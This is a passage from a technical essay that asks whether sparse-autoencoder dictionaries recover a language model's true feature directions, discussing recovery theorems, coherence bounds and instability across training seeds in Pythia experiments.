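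Training can also make learned atoms overlap when the true feature directions do not. Costa, Fel and colleagues built a hierarchy of 20 known features in which 9 child features fire only with their parents. When the true directions were orthogonal, two standard autoencoders learned child atoms that pointed partly along the parents' directions. A matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered the true dictionary, but it too failed when features at the same level had a correlation of 0.9.

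A recovery theorem could resolve this circularity if we could check its assumptions independently. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a recovery theorem for autoencoders trained on the reasoning steps of a language model. It states that, with enough data, any local optimum of training approximates the true dictionary. The theorem assumes that the true directions have coherence μ, which we cannot measure without knowing those directions. It also assumes that k is below c/μ for an unspecified constant c, so it is subject to the square-root barrier.

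If the activations determined the dictionary and training always found it, training runs that differ only in their random seed would learn the same dictionary. Mendoza-Smith compared two dense autoencoders for Pythia-70M and found no counterpart for 68 percent of the features. A feature counted as matched only if the inputs it shared with some feature in the other dictionary made up at least 10 percent of all the inputs on which either fired. Rare features match poorly under this measure, and nearly all features would count as unmatched if they fired on random sets of inputs of the same sizes. Training also used only 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, compared with 512 million for Nelson and colleagues on Pythia-160M, so too little data may explain part of the disagreement.

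Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not give stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four atoms in one plane. Any two of the four can represent every point in the plane, so two encoders can use different supports and still produce identical reconstructions.

**Nearly random directions.** The expander autoencoders score fairly well even though chance largely determines their atoms. With q = 7 on Pythia-70M, training can adjust only 7 of an atom's 512 entries. A feature direction spread evenly over all coordinates can therefore have a cosine of at most √(7/512) ≈ 0.12 with such an atom. When Mendoza-Smith replaced the real activations with reconstructions, this autoencoder still preserved 86 percent as much of the model's predictive performance as the dense one did.

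The atoms also looked meaningful, though less so. Two language models examined the inputs that most strongly activated 25 features of each kind. They proposed a concept for 84 percent of the features in the sparse dictionary and all of those in the dense one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for coherence of meaning was 2.83 for the sparse dictionary and 3.59 for the dense one. Good reconstruction and plausible labels are therefore weak evidence that atoms match the network's own directions.

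### Whether the theorems transfer

The main argument for applying typical-case theorems is that only typical inputs matter. A researcher who interprets ordinary text does not need unique codes for every combination of 10,000 features, and the combinations that rule out worst-case guarantees may never occur. Approximate restricted isometry formalizes this idea.

"Typical" has to refer to the real distribution of codes, not to the random supports that a theorem assumes. In the near-duplicate example, changing only which features fire together raised the number of bad pairs a hundredfold. The real distribution can also change after training. Nelson and colleagues note that their guarantee may not hold outside the training distribution, and for some uses, such as monitoring a model, unusual inputs are the important ones.

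Universality is a second reason for optimism. Many kinds of matrices share the Gaussian weak threshold, and autoencoders usually operate well below it. With eight atoms per dimension, the threshold is about 104 active atoms for m = 512 and about 418 for m = 2,048, whereas Mendoza-Smith used 64. Autoencoders would usually stay below the threshold even if it were somewhat lower for a learned dictionary than for a Gaussian one.

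Near-copies among the feature directions violate the conditions of the universality theorems. Many of the theorems also require the dictionary to be independent of the codes, but training fits the dictionary to the codes. The dual-certificate test described earlier avoids both problems if we apply it to supports and signs from activations not used in training. The test still depends on the encoder for realistic supports, and it covers only exact sparse codes, not the large residuals.

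ℓ1 recovery can succeed far beyond the coherence bound, so the high coherence of some learned dictionaries does not by itself show that recovery will fail. Researchers can also merge near-copies or delete atoms that never fire, but merging helps only if the copies are artifacts of training. If the network uses two nearly parallel directions for different features, merging them discards the distinction between those features.

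The instability across seeds is harder to dismiss, though it could come from the training algorithm rather than from ambiguity in the activations. Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data allow a partial test of this because they meet the assumptions by construction. Each sample is an exact combination of 40 random atoms out of 4,096 in 768 dimensions, and 40 is well below the Gaussian threshold of about 180. TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds still had an overlap of only 0.113, partly because they could not represent the data's negative coefficients. The signed version with the penalty and five encoding steps reached 0.997.

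On real activations, the same five-step method gave the least consistent supports of all the versions tested, even though it had the smallest errors. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main cause, but they also consider whether the dictionaries may be too small. The results are equally compatible with activations that are not sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, in which case there would be no true dictionary for runs with different seeds to converge on.
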